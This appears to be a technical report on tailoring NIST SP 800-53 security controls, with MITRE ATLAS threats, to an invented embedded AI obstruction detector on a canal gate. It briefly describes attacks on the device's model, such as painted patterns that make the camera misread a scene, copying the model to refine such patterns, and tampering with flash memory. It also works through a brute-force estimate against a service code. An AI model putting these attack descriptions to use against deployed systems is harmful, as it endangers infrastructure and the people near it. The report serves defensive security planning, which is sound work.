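# Tailoring NIST SP 800-53 Security Controls to Embedded AI Systems

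## The control catalogue, the threat catalogue and the kind of device in question

Special Publication 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, the safeguards that protect an information system and its data. Civilian federal agencies must apply it, and many companies use it by choice. The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, and no system needs all of them. An agency starts from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and tailors it. Tailoring means removing controls that do not apply, replacing those the system cannot support, filling in the values NIST left blank and adding controls for the threats the system faces.

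NIST wrote the baselines for general-purpose computers that are networked, shared by many users and kept inside buildings. Many AI models run on more limited hardware, such as a small, unguarded processor with little memory inside a camera or a pump. Some baseline controls do not fit that hardware. The model also exposes the device to attacks that ordinary computers do not face, such as a painted pattern that makes a camera's model misread the scene. The usual reference for such attacks is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It is published by MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

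### How SP 800-53 is built

The catalogue sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the companion volume SP 800-53B, lists which controls in these families belong to each of the three security baselines. It also contains a privacy baseline, which applies at every impact level.

| Code | Family | Code | Family |
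|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Access Control | PE | Physical and Environmental Protection |
| AT | Awareness and Training | PL | Planning |
| AU | Audit and Accountability | PM | Program Management |
| CA | Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | PS | Personnel Security |
| CM | Configuration Management | PT | Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency |
| CP | Contingency Planning | RA | Risk Assessment |
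| IA | Identification and Authentication | SA | System and Services Acquisition |
| IR | Incident Response | SC | System and Communications Protection |
| MA | Maintenance | SI | System and Information Integrity |
| MP | Media Protection | SR | Supply Chain Risk Management |

A control's name consists of its family code and a number. AU-4, audit log storage capacity, is one of the shortest and has all the usual parts. Its base text reads "Allocate audit log storage capacity to accommodate", followed by a blank for the "organization-defined audit log retention requirements". That blank is an organization-defined parameter. NIST leaves it open because the right answer depends on the system: an office server might keep a year of logs, a small sensor a day. Until the agency writes something in, an assessor has no way to tell whether 64 KB of log space passes or fails. (Some parameters offer a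 list to choose from instead of an empty space.)

The discussion after the base text explains the control's purpose but adds no requirements. In the discussion of AU-4, NIST points out that a log with too little space may overflow and lose records. A list of related controls comes next, followed by the control enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen the base control. AU-4 has one enhancement, AU-4(1), which requires the system to transfer its logs at a set frequency to another system or storage medium. An agency that selects an enhancement must also select its base control. All three security baselines include AU-4 but not AU-4(1). An agency whose device has almost no storage would therefore have to add AU-4(1) itself, even though such a device may need it more than a server does.

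AU-4 requires enough storage capacity for audit logs but does not require a disk or any other particular means of providing it. Many controls in the catalogue similarly require an outcome and leave the choice of mechanism open. An engineer who reports that a small device's hardware "cannot do" a control may mean that it cannot do the control in the customary way.

### Two meanings of SI

The code SI recently gained a second meaning in US government documents. In the SP 800-53 catalogue it stands for System and Information Integrity, the control family that includes SI-7 on the integrity of software, firmware and information. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs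 agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in reports, websites and policy documents. It keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued, so the family code in SP 800-53 remains the same.

NIST is developing overlays for AI, which are published sets of tailoring decisions for a particular technology or community. In October it renamed the project to comply with the order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* now refers to "Control Overlays for SI Systems", which readers who know the catalogue could easily take to mean overlays for the integrity family. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, predicts wider problems if federal terms diverge from the AI terms in industry standards, state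 laws and compliance programs. From here on, this report uses SI only for the control family and AI for artificial intelligence, even where an agency has changed its wording.

### Where selection and tailoring fall

Agencies apply the catalogue through the NIST Risk Management Framework, which SP 800-37 sets out in seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The organization assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies common controls, which one entity implements once and several systems inherit.
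2. **Categorize.** It rates the harm that would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. **Select.** It chooses a baseline, tailors it and records the result in the system's security plan.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the selected controls in place.
5. **Assess.** Assessors check whether the controls work as intended.
6. **Authorize.** A senior official, the authorizing official, decides whether to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place, and to let the system operate.
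7. **Monitor.** The organization watches for changes in the system and in the threats to it, and revises the controls when it needs to.

Selection and tailoring both belong to the third step, and the rating from the second step determines the baseline. In the sixth step, the authorizing official takes responsibility for every control the agency removed or weakened, so the agency has to write down its reasons. The agency can reopen the whole selection in the seventh step, for instance when it retrains the model or somebody publishes a new way to attack it.

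### How ATLAS is organized

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and many of its entries link to an ATT&CK counterpart. According to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an article from a security training body, ATLAS differs in covering attacks that enter through training pipelines, model interfaces and other parts that a conventional network does not have.

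The top level consists of tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, from Reconnaissance to Impact. Two of them clearly apply to devices in the field. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the entry for Initial Access lists an edge device such as a sensor platform among the possible targets. The entry for AI Model Access includes access to the physical environment where the system collects its data. By that definition, anyone who can walk in front of a system's camera has some access to its model.

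Techniques are the methods attackers use to pursue the goals that tactics describe. Their numbers begin with AML.T, and many have narrower sub-techniques. A technique can serve several tactics. Evading a model (AML.T0015), for example, serves three. Each technique also has labels for the kinds of system it concerns, including Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. An agency can use these labels to start narrowing the list quickly. For example, a model that only classifies images falls under Predictive AI.

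Another label gives the technique's maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system in an exercise or demonstration, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The website lets users filter by maturity, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents as a way to set priorities. Using the filter this way needs some care with field devices, because the label reflects what people have discovered and reported, and an attack on a device that nobody visits may go unreported for a long time.

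Mitigations, whose numbers begin with AML.M, are the defences. MITRE links them to the techniques they counter and files them as policy, AI-technical or cyber-technical measures. They are looser than SP 800-53 controls because they have no parameters to fill in and belong to no baseline. Case studies record attacks and are classed as incidents or exercises. In one incident, two people in China defeated the camera-based facial recognition check on a local government tax system, set up a shell company and fraudulently collected $77 million.

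ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025, MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Release 2026.07, with entries up to July 31, 2026, contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, more than 75 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. EC-Council reported 57 case studies in August 2026, but the current number may be higher. It also reported only 35 mitigations, which suggests that it was describing a release from before July 21, when MITRE began adding the last two.

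Much of this growth has little to do with small devices. Cunningham and Dotter highlight AI agents and large language models as areas where their project expanded coverage, and 11 of the 37 mitigations deal with agents or generative models. A simple image classifier needs none of those 11. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so an agency that relies on it for tailoring should record which release it used. Otherwise, a later reviewer will not know whether the agency rejected a technique or never saw it.

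In mitigation AML.M0017, MITRE warns that putting models on edge devices can widen the attack surface and suggests serving them from the cloud instead, which is not an option for many devices.

### Embedded AI systems and their hardware

An embedded AI system is a device with a dedicated function that runs a trained model on its own limited hardware. This definition excludes phones, because their owners can use them for almost anything, and cameras that stream video to a server, because the model runs on the server. It still covers a wide range of hardware. The figures below are approximate ranges for common parts.

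| | Microcontroller | Larger edge processor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage | 256 KB to 4 MB | 8 GB or more |
| Working memory | 64 KB to 1 MB | 1 to 16 GB |
| Clock speed | 50 to 600 MHz, usually one core | 1 to 2.5 GHz, several cores |
| Power while computing | tens to hundreds of milliwatts | about 3 to 25 watts |
| Operating system | none, or a small real-time system | usually Linux |

A Linux board has at least a thousand times as much working memory as a microcontroller. It can run much of the same logging and encryption software as a server, while a microcontroller has room for only the parts its engineers choose to build in. The fact that a device is embedded is therefore a poor reason by itself to drop a control, and an agency needs the specifications of its actual device.

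Five terms recur in discussions of such hardware:

- **Flash** is storage that keeps its contents without power, and it usually holds both the program and the model.
- **RAM** is the fast working memory in which the processor keeps images and intermediate results, and it loses its contents when the power goes.
- A **quantized model** stores its numbers at reduced precision, often as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit values, which cuts its size to roughly a quarter.
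- A **deadline** is the time by which a computation must finish for its result to be of use.
- A **side channel** is an unintended signal, such as a chip's power draw or timing, from which an attacker can work out secrets like an encryption key.

### The canal gate detector

The example throughout this report is an invented device, and every figure for it is an assumption. A civilian federal agency operates a canal with a motor-driven gate. A camera films the opening, and a small computer beside it runs a model to detect obstructions. When the model detects one, the device stops the gate without human intervention.

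| Feature | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Processor | one core |
| Flash | 4 MB |
| RAM | 1 MB |
| Model | 1,100 KB, quantized |
| Image rate | one every 100 ms |
| Power | solar |
| Communications | radio link at 1 kbit/s |
| Location | unattended outdoor cabinet |

The model is larger than the entire RAM (1 MB is 1,024 KB), so the processor cannot load a full copy and has to read the model piece by piece from flash each time it examines an image. The gate's decisions therefore depend directly on the model in flash, and anyone who can rewrite that memory can change what the gate does.

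The radio link rules out MITRE's suggestion of moving the model to the cloud. The link can carry only 100 bits, or about 12 bytes, in the 100 ms between two images. Even a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, at one byte per pixel, is 73,728 bits and would take about 74 seconds to send. The camera would take more than 700 further images in that time. The same link also has to carry every alarm, log record and software update.

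Because the device has only one core, any security task that runs on the processor takes time from the model. It also drains the solar-charged battery, which may have to last through several dark days. An attacker at the cabinet can spend hours alone with the hardware, which an intruder in a data centre can rarely do. The attacker could tamper with the lens, connect to the circuit board or measure its power draw for a side-channel attack.

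If the detector misses an obstruction, the gate may close on a boat or a swimmer. If it reports an obstruction that is not there, the gate stops, and if it stops in the wrong position during a flood, water could get into fields and houses.

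## Choosing the starting set: impact levels, baselines and overlays

The canal agency needs a baseline before it can tailor anything. The choice of baseline depends on how much harm a security failure could do, not on the device's hardware. Two mandatory Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) set out the procedure, and agencies cannot obtain waivers from them. An agency first rates the possible harm under FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). It then turns the ratings into a single impact level under FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006).

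### Rating the possible harm

Under FIPS 199, an agency rates three kinds of loss separately, each on a three-level scale. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches people who have no right to it. Integrity is lost when somebody changes or destroys information without authorization, and availability is lost when the people or machines that need information cannot get it in time.

| Rating | Effect on the agency's work | Effect on people |
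|---|---|---|
| Low | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less well | Minor harm |
| Moderate | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less well | Significant harm, without death or serious life-threatening injury |
| High | It cannot perform one or more primary functions | Death or serious life-threatening injury |

The definitions also cover damaged assets and financial loss, but they give no dollar amounts, so two agencies could rate the same harm differently. The threshold for injuries is much clearer. If an agency can expect a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to kill somebody, the rating is high.

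Most systems hold several types of information. The agency rates each type and then takes the highest rating for each kind of loss, which NIST calls the high water mark. In one NIST example, a power plant's control system holds real-time sensor data and routine administrative records. The plant's managers see no harm in disclosing the sensor data but rate its integrity and availability high. They rate the administrative records low for all three. The system as a whole is therefore rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. Its confidentiality rating cannot fall below low, because every system holds information of its own, such as settings, that needs protection. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an attacker who learned how the system works could do more harm than the two types of information suggest.

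The canal gate detector has a similar shape, with less at stake:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images and obstruction results | low | moderate | moderate |
| Maintenance records and logs | low | low | low |
| Whole device | low | moderate | moderate |

Confidentiality is low because the camera films a stretch of water that anyone can see from the bank. Integrity is moderate because a false result could close the gate on somebody or stop it in the wrong position during a flood. A failed detector could also leave the gate stuck, so availability is moderate too.

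The two moderate ratings depend on further assumptions about this invented site. Flood water would ruin crops and ground floors but would be too shallow and slow to endanger the people inside. The gate's drive has a mechanical clutch that slips before the gate can press hard enough to cause a life-threatening injury. The clutch can count in the rating because it is separate from the computer and works even if an attacker controls the device. A force limit in the device's software should not count, because anyone who can rewrite the model can probably rewrite the limit too.

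Different facts about injury would make the device high-impact:

- The gate could hold a swimmer under water, which takes far less force than crushing a person.
- The clutch has rusted solid, or nobody has tested it.
- Flood water could reach sleeping people quickly, for instance in basement flats.
- A closed gate would cut off water that lives depend on, such as a hospital's supply.

Any one of these would be enough. The agency could not object that an attack is unlikely, because the ratings measure the harm if a loss occurs. It considers threats and vulnerabilities later, when it assesses the risk. But it does not have to rate every far-fetched chain of events, because the definitions refer to effects that an agency could expect.

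Confidentiality is the most debatable of the three ratings. The device stores its model and its radio keys, and an attacker with a copy of the model could try out painted patterns at home until one fooled it. A leak could therefore lead to a loss of integrity, so the agency could reasonably raise confidentiality to moderate, as the power plant's managers did. For a civilian agency, raising it would not change the baseline.

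### From three ratings to one baseline

FIPS 200 applies the high water mark a second time, now across the three ratings:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

For the gate detector, this is max(low, moderate, moderate), which is moderate. Three ratings with three possible values each give 27 combinations. One produces a low-impact system, seven produce a moderate-impact system and 19 produce a high-impact system. A single high rating makes the whole system high-impact, so each rating deserves careful argument.

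NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that the three objectives depend on one another and that a compromise of one usually affects the others, as with the stolen model. However, the rule also means that controls that protect only confidentiality enter the gate detector's set at moderate strength, even though its confidentiality rating is low. The agency may be able to lower some of these controls during tailoring.

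The impact level leads directly to one of the three security baselines in SP 800-53B. These are their sizes, with each enhancement counted as a separate entry:

| Baseline | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|
| Low | 149 |
| Moderate | 287 |
| High | 370 |

The gate detector starts with 287 entries. Many of them concern policies, training and staff screening, which the agency already handles centrally and which use none of the device's memory. A high rating would add 83. These include real-time alerts when logging fails, AU-5(2), and cryptographic protection of the log, AU-9(3). The alerts would need the slow radio link, and the cryptography would take processor time from the model.

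Under FIPS 200, the tailored baseline is a minimum. Agencies must use every control in it unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception.

### How the rules differ for national security systems

FIPS 200 does not apply to national security systems, such as those used by intelligence agencies or for military command. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the rules for them in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually cited as CNSSI 1253.

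CNSS keeps the FIPS 199 ratings but drops the second high water mark, so a system retains all three ratings, written in a form such as L-M-M. The tables in CNSSI 1253 show which objectives each control serves. The gate detector would start with the low set for confidentiality and the moderate sets for integrity and availability. Raising its confidentiality rating to moderate would add controls, whereas under FIPS 200 it would change nothing. CNSS prefers this method because it assigns controls more precisely and leaves less tailoring for later. CNSS also forbids agencies to alter a rating merely because managers want stricter or lighter controls. Agencies have to make such changes through tailoring, where the reasons are visible.

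The CNSS baselines include NIST's controls and add others because CNSS assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats are targeting the systems and may already be inside them. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, patient attacker with ample resources, often a state. CNSS also fills in some of the parameters that NIST leaves blank.

The Department of Defense (DoD) requires defence organizations to use the CNSSI 1253 controls for all their systems, not only national security systems, under an October 2023 memorandum cited in its guide to AI systems (DoD, 2025). One likely reason is that national security systems can share networks with other military systems, so a weakly protected system could give an attacker a way into the others. Another is that a single set of controls makes it easier for one part of the department to accept another's assessment without repeating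 it. The rule also covers the Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the department and operates locks and dams across the country. If the Corps ran the canal gate, the detector would start from the L-M-M set.

### Testing the baselines' assumptions

NIST presents the baselines as suitable for all types of computing platforms, including industrial control systems. It also lists five working assumptions behind them, and one of these is that systems are general-purpose. An industrial system can satisfy both statements only after tailoring. The gate detector fits the five assumptions unevenly:

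| Assumption | The gate detector | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Information stays useful for a relatively long time, such as days or weeks | An image is useful for about 100 ms, but the model, keys and logs last much longer | In part |
| Several people use the system, at the same time or in turn | Nobody logs in during normal operation, but technicians visit in turn | Barely |
| Some information is off limits to some authorized users | Technicians may see everything except the keys | Barely |
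| Systems are networked and general-purpose | It has a radio link but only one function | In part |
| The organization has the structure, resources and infrastructure for the controls | A federal agency does | Yes |

According to NIST, some controls in the baseline may not apply if an assumption fails. This gives the agency a reason to examine those controls, but it still has to assess the risk before dropping any. The row on persistent information shows why, since a control that protects stored data is of little use for images that the device overwrites ten times a second but essential for the model in flash, because the gate's behaviour depends on that model.

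The assumption about resources concerns the organization, so the detector's 1 MB of RAM has no bearing on it. NIST notes that federal agencies generally meet it, while municipalities, first responders and small businesses may not. An irrigation district with five employees could fairly say that it has nobody to review logs, but the agency in this example could not.

NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address and that probably call for extra controls. They include insider threats, advanced persistent threats, classified information, information with special legal protection and connections between different security domains. The first two are plausible at the canal, because a contractor with a key to the cabinet is a potential insider and a hostile state might take an interest in water infrastructure. The moderate baseline therefore needs additions as well as cuts to fit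 the gate detector.

Neither list mentions trained models or attackers with physical access to the hardware. Many organizations have devices with the same mismatches, and it would be wasteful for each to resolve them alone. NIST recommends overlays for such cases. An overlay serves a group of similar systems, so the agency would not write one for a single gate, although it might for several hundred.

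### The operational technology overlay

Operational technology (OT) is NIST's term for programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world, such as factory controllers, building automation and transport systems. The gate detector is an OT system. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023) contains an overlay for OT systems at all three impact levels. NIST calls the overlay a partial tailoring and expects users to refine it further.

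Four of its additions matter at the canal:

| Control | Baselines in SP 800-53B | Baselines in the OT overlay |
|---|---|---|
| AU-4(1), transfer of logs to other storage | none | low, moderate, high |
| CP-12, safe mode | none | low, moderate, high |
| AC-17(9), disconnecting or disabling remote access | none | low, moderate, high |
| AC-17(10), authenticating remote commands | none | moderate, high |

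With the overlay, the agency no longer has to add AU-4(1) itself. CP-12 requires a system to enter a restricted mode of operation when it detects conditions the organization has defined. At the canal, such a condition could be the loss of a camera's picture, and the restricted mode could let the gate move only under manual control. The two enhancements of AC-17 address false commands sent over the radio link. They would let the agency shut off the link and would require the device to check who sent a command before acting on it.

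NIST also removed every control that appears only in the privacy baseline, because privacy risks in OT vary by sector and organization. Each organization has to decide for itself which of those controls to apply, and an agency that points a camera at public water should not skip that decision.

Much of the overlay consists of notes on how to interpret a control in an OT setting. One concerns AC-11, device lock, which blocks access to an unattended screen. According to the note as it appears in CSF Tools' *AC-11*, a web copy of the catalogue entry, the control assumes a staffed place where users interact with displays. Organizations may tailor it where there is no display, where the equipment sits in a locked enclosure or where operators must respond immediately in an emergency. The gate detector has no display, so the agency can cite this note as part of its reason for dropping AC-11.

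NIST addresses timing and safety throughout the guide, which it describes as covering the performance, reliability and safety requirements of OT. For example, it warns that antivirus software may be inadvisable on some devices because of their run-time requirements, and that scanning a network by sending messages to its devices can make them unstable.

The guide offers much less on trained models. Its appendix on security tools covers machine learning, but as a way to detect unusual activity on a network. The same appendix suggests hashing critical files such as program logic, which means computing a short, fixed-size value from a file and comparing it with a later one to see whether the file has changed. The agency could hash the model file too, but this would not detect someone painting a pattern on a boat that the model then misreads, because the file stays the same.

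### NIST's planned overlays for AI

NIST's AI overlays should eventually fill part of this gap. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project was renamed in October, and its short name changed from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST describes the overlays as a resource and a starting point, and no organization has to use them.

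The predictive AI use case fits the gate detector because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes classification services in this group, and the detector classifies images. The other examples, such as reviewing job applications and assessing credit, are office work.

The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It divides the work into five reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, and IR 8605A to 8605D will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents, respectively. The outline for predictive AI uses two cases. In one, a model analyses equipment sensor data, predicts failures and creates maintenance work orders. In the other, a model screens job applicants. The organization may run the model itself or use a cloud provider.

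The maintenance case is closer to the canal case because its input also comes from sensors. However, a wrong maintenance prediction produces an unnecessary work order or a late repair, and a technician has time to notice the mistake, while the canal gate acts on a wrong result immediately.

The outline assumes that an organization has rated its AI system moderate and has already put the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay lists only the controls needed for risks specific to AI. This assumption fits the gate detector, which is rated moderate here. If the agency had rated it high, the overlay would build on a smaller set of controls than the detector needed. NIST invited alternatives to this assumption and intends to revisit it.

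The overlay may include an enhancement without its base control, because NIST expects the IT system beneath the AI to provide it already. This less obvious assumption fits the gate detector badly. An office model usually runs on a server with an operating system, user accounts and a logging service, but the detector has one chip, and its engineers have to build whatever the model depends on. The agency should therefore check for the base control each time it takes an enhancement from this overlay.

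NIST develops the overlay from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI. It maps the attacks to SP 800-53 controls, identifies which of these controls are already in the moderate baseline, and tailors the controls for each case. The overlay can include controls from the baseline, with added guidance on how to apply them to AI. The taxonomy is separate from ATLAS, although their identifiers look similar. For example, "NIST AML.011" is from the NIST taxonomy, and identifiers for ATLAS techniques begin with "AML.T".

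The outline gives 11 controls as examples, including least privilege (AC-6) and vulnerability scanning (RA-5). Its summary table marks all 11 for new explanatory text, only RA-5 for a parameter value as well, and none for a change to the requirement itself. Several controls on a longer list of candidates suit the gate detector, such as input validation (SI-10), fail-safe procedures (SI-17) and component provenance (SR-4). The two candidates from the physical family, automatic voltage controls and environmental alarms, suit a server room better than a cabinet that a stranger can force open. NIST states that the list is incomplete, so later drafts may add more.

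NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on June 30, 2026. On December 2, 2026, the NIST project page still listed no public draft. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, an agency can use the outline as a checklist but should not cite it as a settled overlay.

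### The Defense Department's guide

The Department of Defense has already finished its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. Version 2, dated July 14, 2025, applies to any AI system that the department or its contractors operate, from acquisition to disposal. It is not retroactive, but DoD encourages owners of systems already in operation to use it during upgrades and annual control reviews.

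Despite this wide scope, the guide is mostly advice. DoD describes its contents as tailoring guidance and best practices, and lets system owners decide which recommendations are appropriate and feasible. The separate requirement to assess and authorize every system still applies. The guide does not set performance expectations for models, which the department covers elsewhere. It also leaves out zero trust, a security approach in which no user or device gets access just for being inside the network.

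DoD relied heavily on ATLAS for the guide, and an appendix maps threats to recommended controls. A civilian agency can use those tables, but the recommendations come from CNSSI 1253, so the agency has to check whether its own baseline already contains each control.

Two pieces of the department's advice apply well to the canal. The first is to review a system's rating at least at every reauthorization, because its outputs and uses may change. If the canal agency later used the detector to decide when swimmers may enter the water, it could no longer safely rely on the present ratings. DoD also notes that a model can inherit controls from the infrastructure beneath it, and wants model developers to see the weaknesses found there. On the gate detector, that infrastructure is the firmware on the same chip, so the model is only as well protected as the firmware.

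### Needs that fall between the overlays

For the gate detector, a sensible starting set is the moderate baseline with the OT overlay applied. The agency can then use NIST's AI outline and the DoD guide to look for missing controls. This still leaves gaps where the concerns of OT and AI meet:

| Need | OT overlay | NIST's AI outline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour after a failure | Adds CP-12 | Lists SI-17 as a candidate |
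| Protection against attacks on the model | Not covered | Its main subject |
| Security tasks that share one small processor with a model | General warnings about run-time limits | Not covered |
| Protection of a model on hardware that an attacker can open | Physical access controls, with nothing specific to models | Not covered |
| A staged scene that makes a machine move at once | Not covered | Input validation, for office workflows |

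The last three rows are the hardest, because combining the two overlays does not fill them. The OT overlay helps an agency see that a security task must not delay the gate, and the AI outline helps it see that the model needs protection. Neither explains how to check a 1,100 KB model on a single core that has to examine an image every 100 ms. The DoD guide does not explain this either, because it is general guidance for many kinds of AI system and leaves the limits of a particular processor to the system's owner.

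Overlays can conflict when several are used together. NIST suggests that overlay authors explain how to combine their overlays with others, and warns against widely divergent overlays on the same topic. CNSS goes further by requiring the authorizing official and the senior official for privacy to resolve conflicts together, in coordination with the owners of the information and the system and with whoever oversees risk across the organization. The canal agency does not have to follow this rule, but its authorizing official must approve the security plan anyway and is therefore the natural person to decide.

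Some apparent conflicts between controls disappear once the agency fills in a parameter. SI-7(5), a candidate in NIST's AI outline, requires an automatic response when a system detects tampering with its software or data. One permitted response is to shut the system down, which could leave the gate stuck in a flood. The agency can satisfy both SI-7(5) and CP-12 by choosing a different response from SI-7(5)'s list and naming CP-12's safe mode as the action.

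Two overlays conflict when one requires a control and the other permits its removal. Suppose a future AI overlay required AC-11 (device lock) on every console from which staff can load a new model. The OT notes allow an agency to tailor the same control if operators must respond immediately in an emergency. No parameter value would resolve this conflict. The authorizing official would have to judge whether the greater danger at that console is an unauthorized person loading a false model or an operator being locked out during a flood, and record the reasons in the security plan.

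## The tailoring steps and the rules that limit them

Tailoring for the gate detector starts with the 287 entries of the moderate baseline and the additions from the OT overlay. The agency has to decide what each entry means for one chip in an outdoor cabinet. SP 800-53B describes six tailoring activities and allows agencies to add others.

| Activity | What goes in | What the agency decides | What it records |
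|---|---|---|---|
| Common controls | Controls that others already provide | Whether the device can inherit them | The provider, and any part left to the device |
| Scoping | The baseline and the facts about the device | Whether each control applies, and to which component | The ground and the facts behind it |
| Compensating controls | Controls the device needs but cannot support | What would give comparable protection | The replacement, the reasons and the remaining risk |
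| Parameter values | Controls with blanks | A value for each blank | The value, which becomes part of the control |
| Supplementation | The risk assessment | Which controls to add | The addition and the threat or law behind it |
| Implementation detail | Controls too general to build from | What exactly engineers should build | The specification |

### Common controls

The agency's personnel office screens the canal technicians under PS-3 (personnel screening). The detector inherits that control, so its engineers have nothing to build for it. The provider of a common control must make its assessment results available. The system owner and the authorizing official then judge whether the protection is good enough for the inheriting device. Guards at headquarters may satisfy PE-3 (physical access control) for every server in the building, but they don't protect a cabinet on a canal bank.

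Some controls are hybrid, meaning a common provider does part of the work and the system's owner does the rest. For SI-2 (flaw remediation), a central team can track vulnerabilities and test patches, but a technician may still have to install the patches at the canal. If the security plan listed SI-2 as fully inherited, the central team could keep testing patches that no one installed on the device.

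### Scoping considerations

A control applies only to the components that provide or support the function it covers. AC-2 (account management) applies to the detector's processor, where technicians log in, but not to the camera sensor, which has no accounts. The control stays in the plan but covers fewer components. If no component supports a control, the agency should check whether the designers left out something the device needs.

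The operating environment is another ground for scoping. NIST names cyber-physical systems, sensors, devices with limited functions such as digital cameras, and systems with very limited or sporadic bandwidth. The gate detector fits all of these descriptions, but the agency still has to show how the circumstance affects the particular control. SC-7(7) restricts split tunnelling, in which a remote device connects to the agency's network and another network at the same time. The detector has only one link, so the enhancement does not apply. The link's slowness is a much weaker reason to drop SC-8(1), which requires cryptographic protection for transmitted data, because an 8-byte code to authenticate a message would take only 64 ms to send at 1 kbit/s.

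Controls that refer to a specific technology apply only if the system uses or must use that technology. The detector sends to a fixed radio address and never looks up a network name, so the agency can drop SC-21, which covers secure name lookup. If a control calls for an automated mechanism that nobody sells, an agency does not have to develop one, but it may need a manual procedure as a compensating control.

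The agency can also tailor a control that would interfere with the mission or endanger people. AC-7 limits failed logins, and one permitted response is to lock the account until an administrator releases it. Anybody at the cabinet could then lock the technicians out before a flood by typing wrong codes. That is a good reason to reject the lockout, but not to remove AC-7, because the agency can choose a delay between attempts instead.

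### Lowering controls that serve one objective

NIST lets an agency partly undo the effect of the high water mark. If a control supports only one or two of the three security objectives, the agency can replace it with its version in a lower baseline. If the lower baseline has no version, the agency can modify or remove the control.

Ten controls and enhancements on NIST's list support only confidentiality. Eight of them are in the moderate baseline and none is in the low one. Most concern storage media, cabling or output devices, but SC-4 (information in shared system resources) affects the detector's software. The control requires a system to prevent unauthorized or unintended transfers of information through resources that users or programs share. The detector uses the same 1 MB of RAM for images, pieces of the model and radio keys at different times. Someone who opened a diagnostic session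 could read what an earlier task had left there.

The agency may remove SC-4 only if three conditions hold:

1. The change matches the FIPS 199 rating for confidentiality, as it stood before the high water mark.
2. The organization's risk assessment supports the change.
3. The change does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information in the system.

The low confidentiality rating satisfies the condition on ratings. The risk assessment would have to examine who can read the RAM and what they would find. The main obstacle is the need to protect security-relevant information, because someone who recovered a radio key could send the gate false commands.

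One solution is to keep the keys in a separate chip that never releases them into RAM. Another is to modify SC-4 so that it covers only the memory that holds keys. Overwriting a 32-byte key takes eight four-byte writes, compared with 262,144 for the whole RAM. The case for removing SC-4 is also weaker if a thief could use leftover pieces of the model to plan an attack.

Raising the confidentiality rating to moderate would not change the baseline, but the agency could no longer use this downgrade rule to lower SC-4 or the seven other controls. It already cannot use the rule for integrity controls such as SI-7 and SI-10, because the detector's integrity rating is moderate.

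### Compensating controls

A compensating control is appropriate when the agency cannot implement a baseline control but still needs its protection. The usual reasons are technical infeasibility, excessive cost or harm to the mission. NIST attaches four duties:

- Select the replacement from the SP 800-53 catalogue.
- Explain how it satisfies the requirement and why the agency could not implement the baseline control.
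- Use a suitable control from another source only if the catalogue has none.
- Assess and accept the risk that comes with the replacement.

CM-8(3), a baseline enhancement, requires automated detection of unauthorized hardware, software and firmware. The detector can check its own files, but it may be unable to detect an extra board clipped to its circuits. A technician could compare the circuit board with a reference photograph at every visit. The plan would then have to document that an attacker could attach a board after one visit and remove it before the next.

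If that gap is too large, the agency may need more than one replacement. It should avoid counting a control as a replacement if the baseline already requires it, because the device would have had that protection anyway. Compensating controls can also be temporary. If the next version of the circuit board could detect added hardware, the agency would need the photograph only until it installed that version.

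### Parameters, additions and specifications

Some parameter values come from law or policy, while others depend on the device. Suppose the gate detector's service port has a six-digit code and accepts ten guesses a second. Someone could try all million codes in about 28 hours. If the agency completes AC-7 with a limit of five wrong guesses followed by a one-minute delay, the same search would take about 139 days. An attacker who spent eight hours at the cabinet would have a 0.24% chance of success, compared with about 29% without the delay. A technician who mistyped the code five times would lose only a minute.

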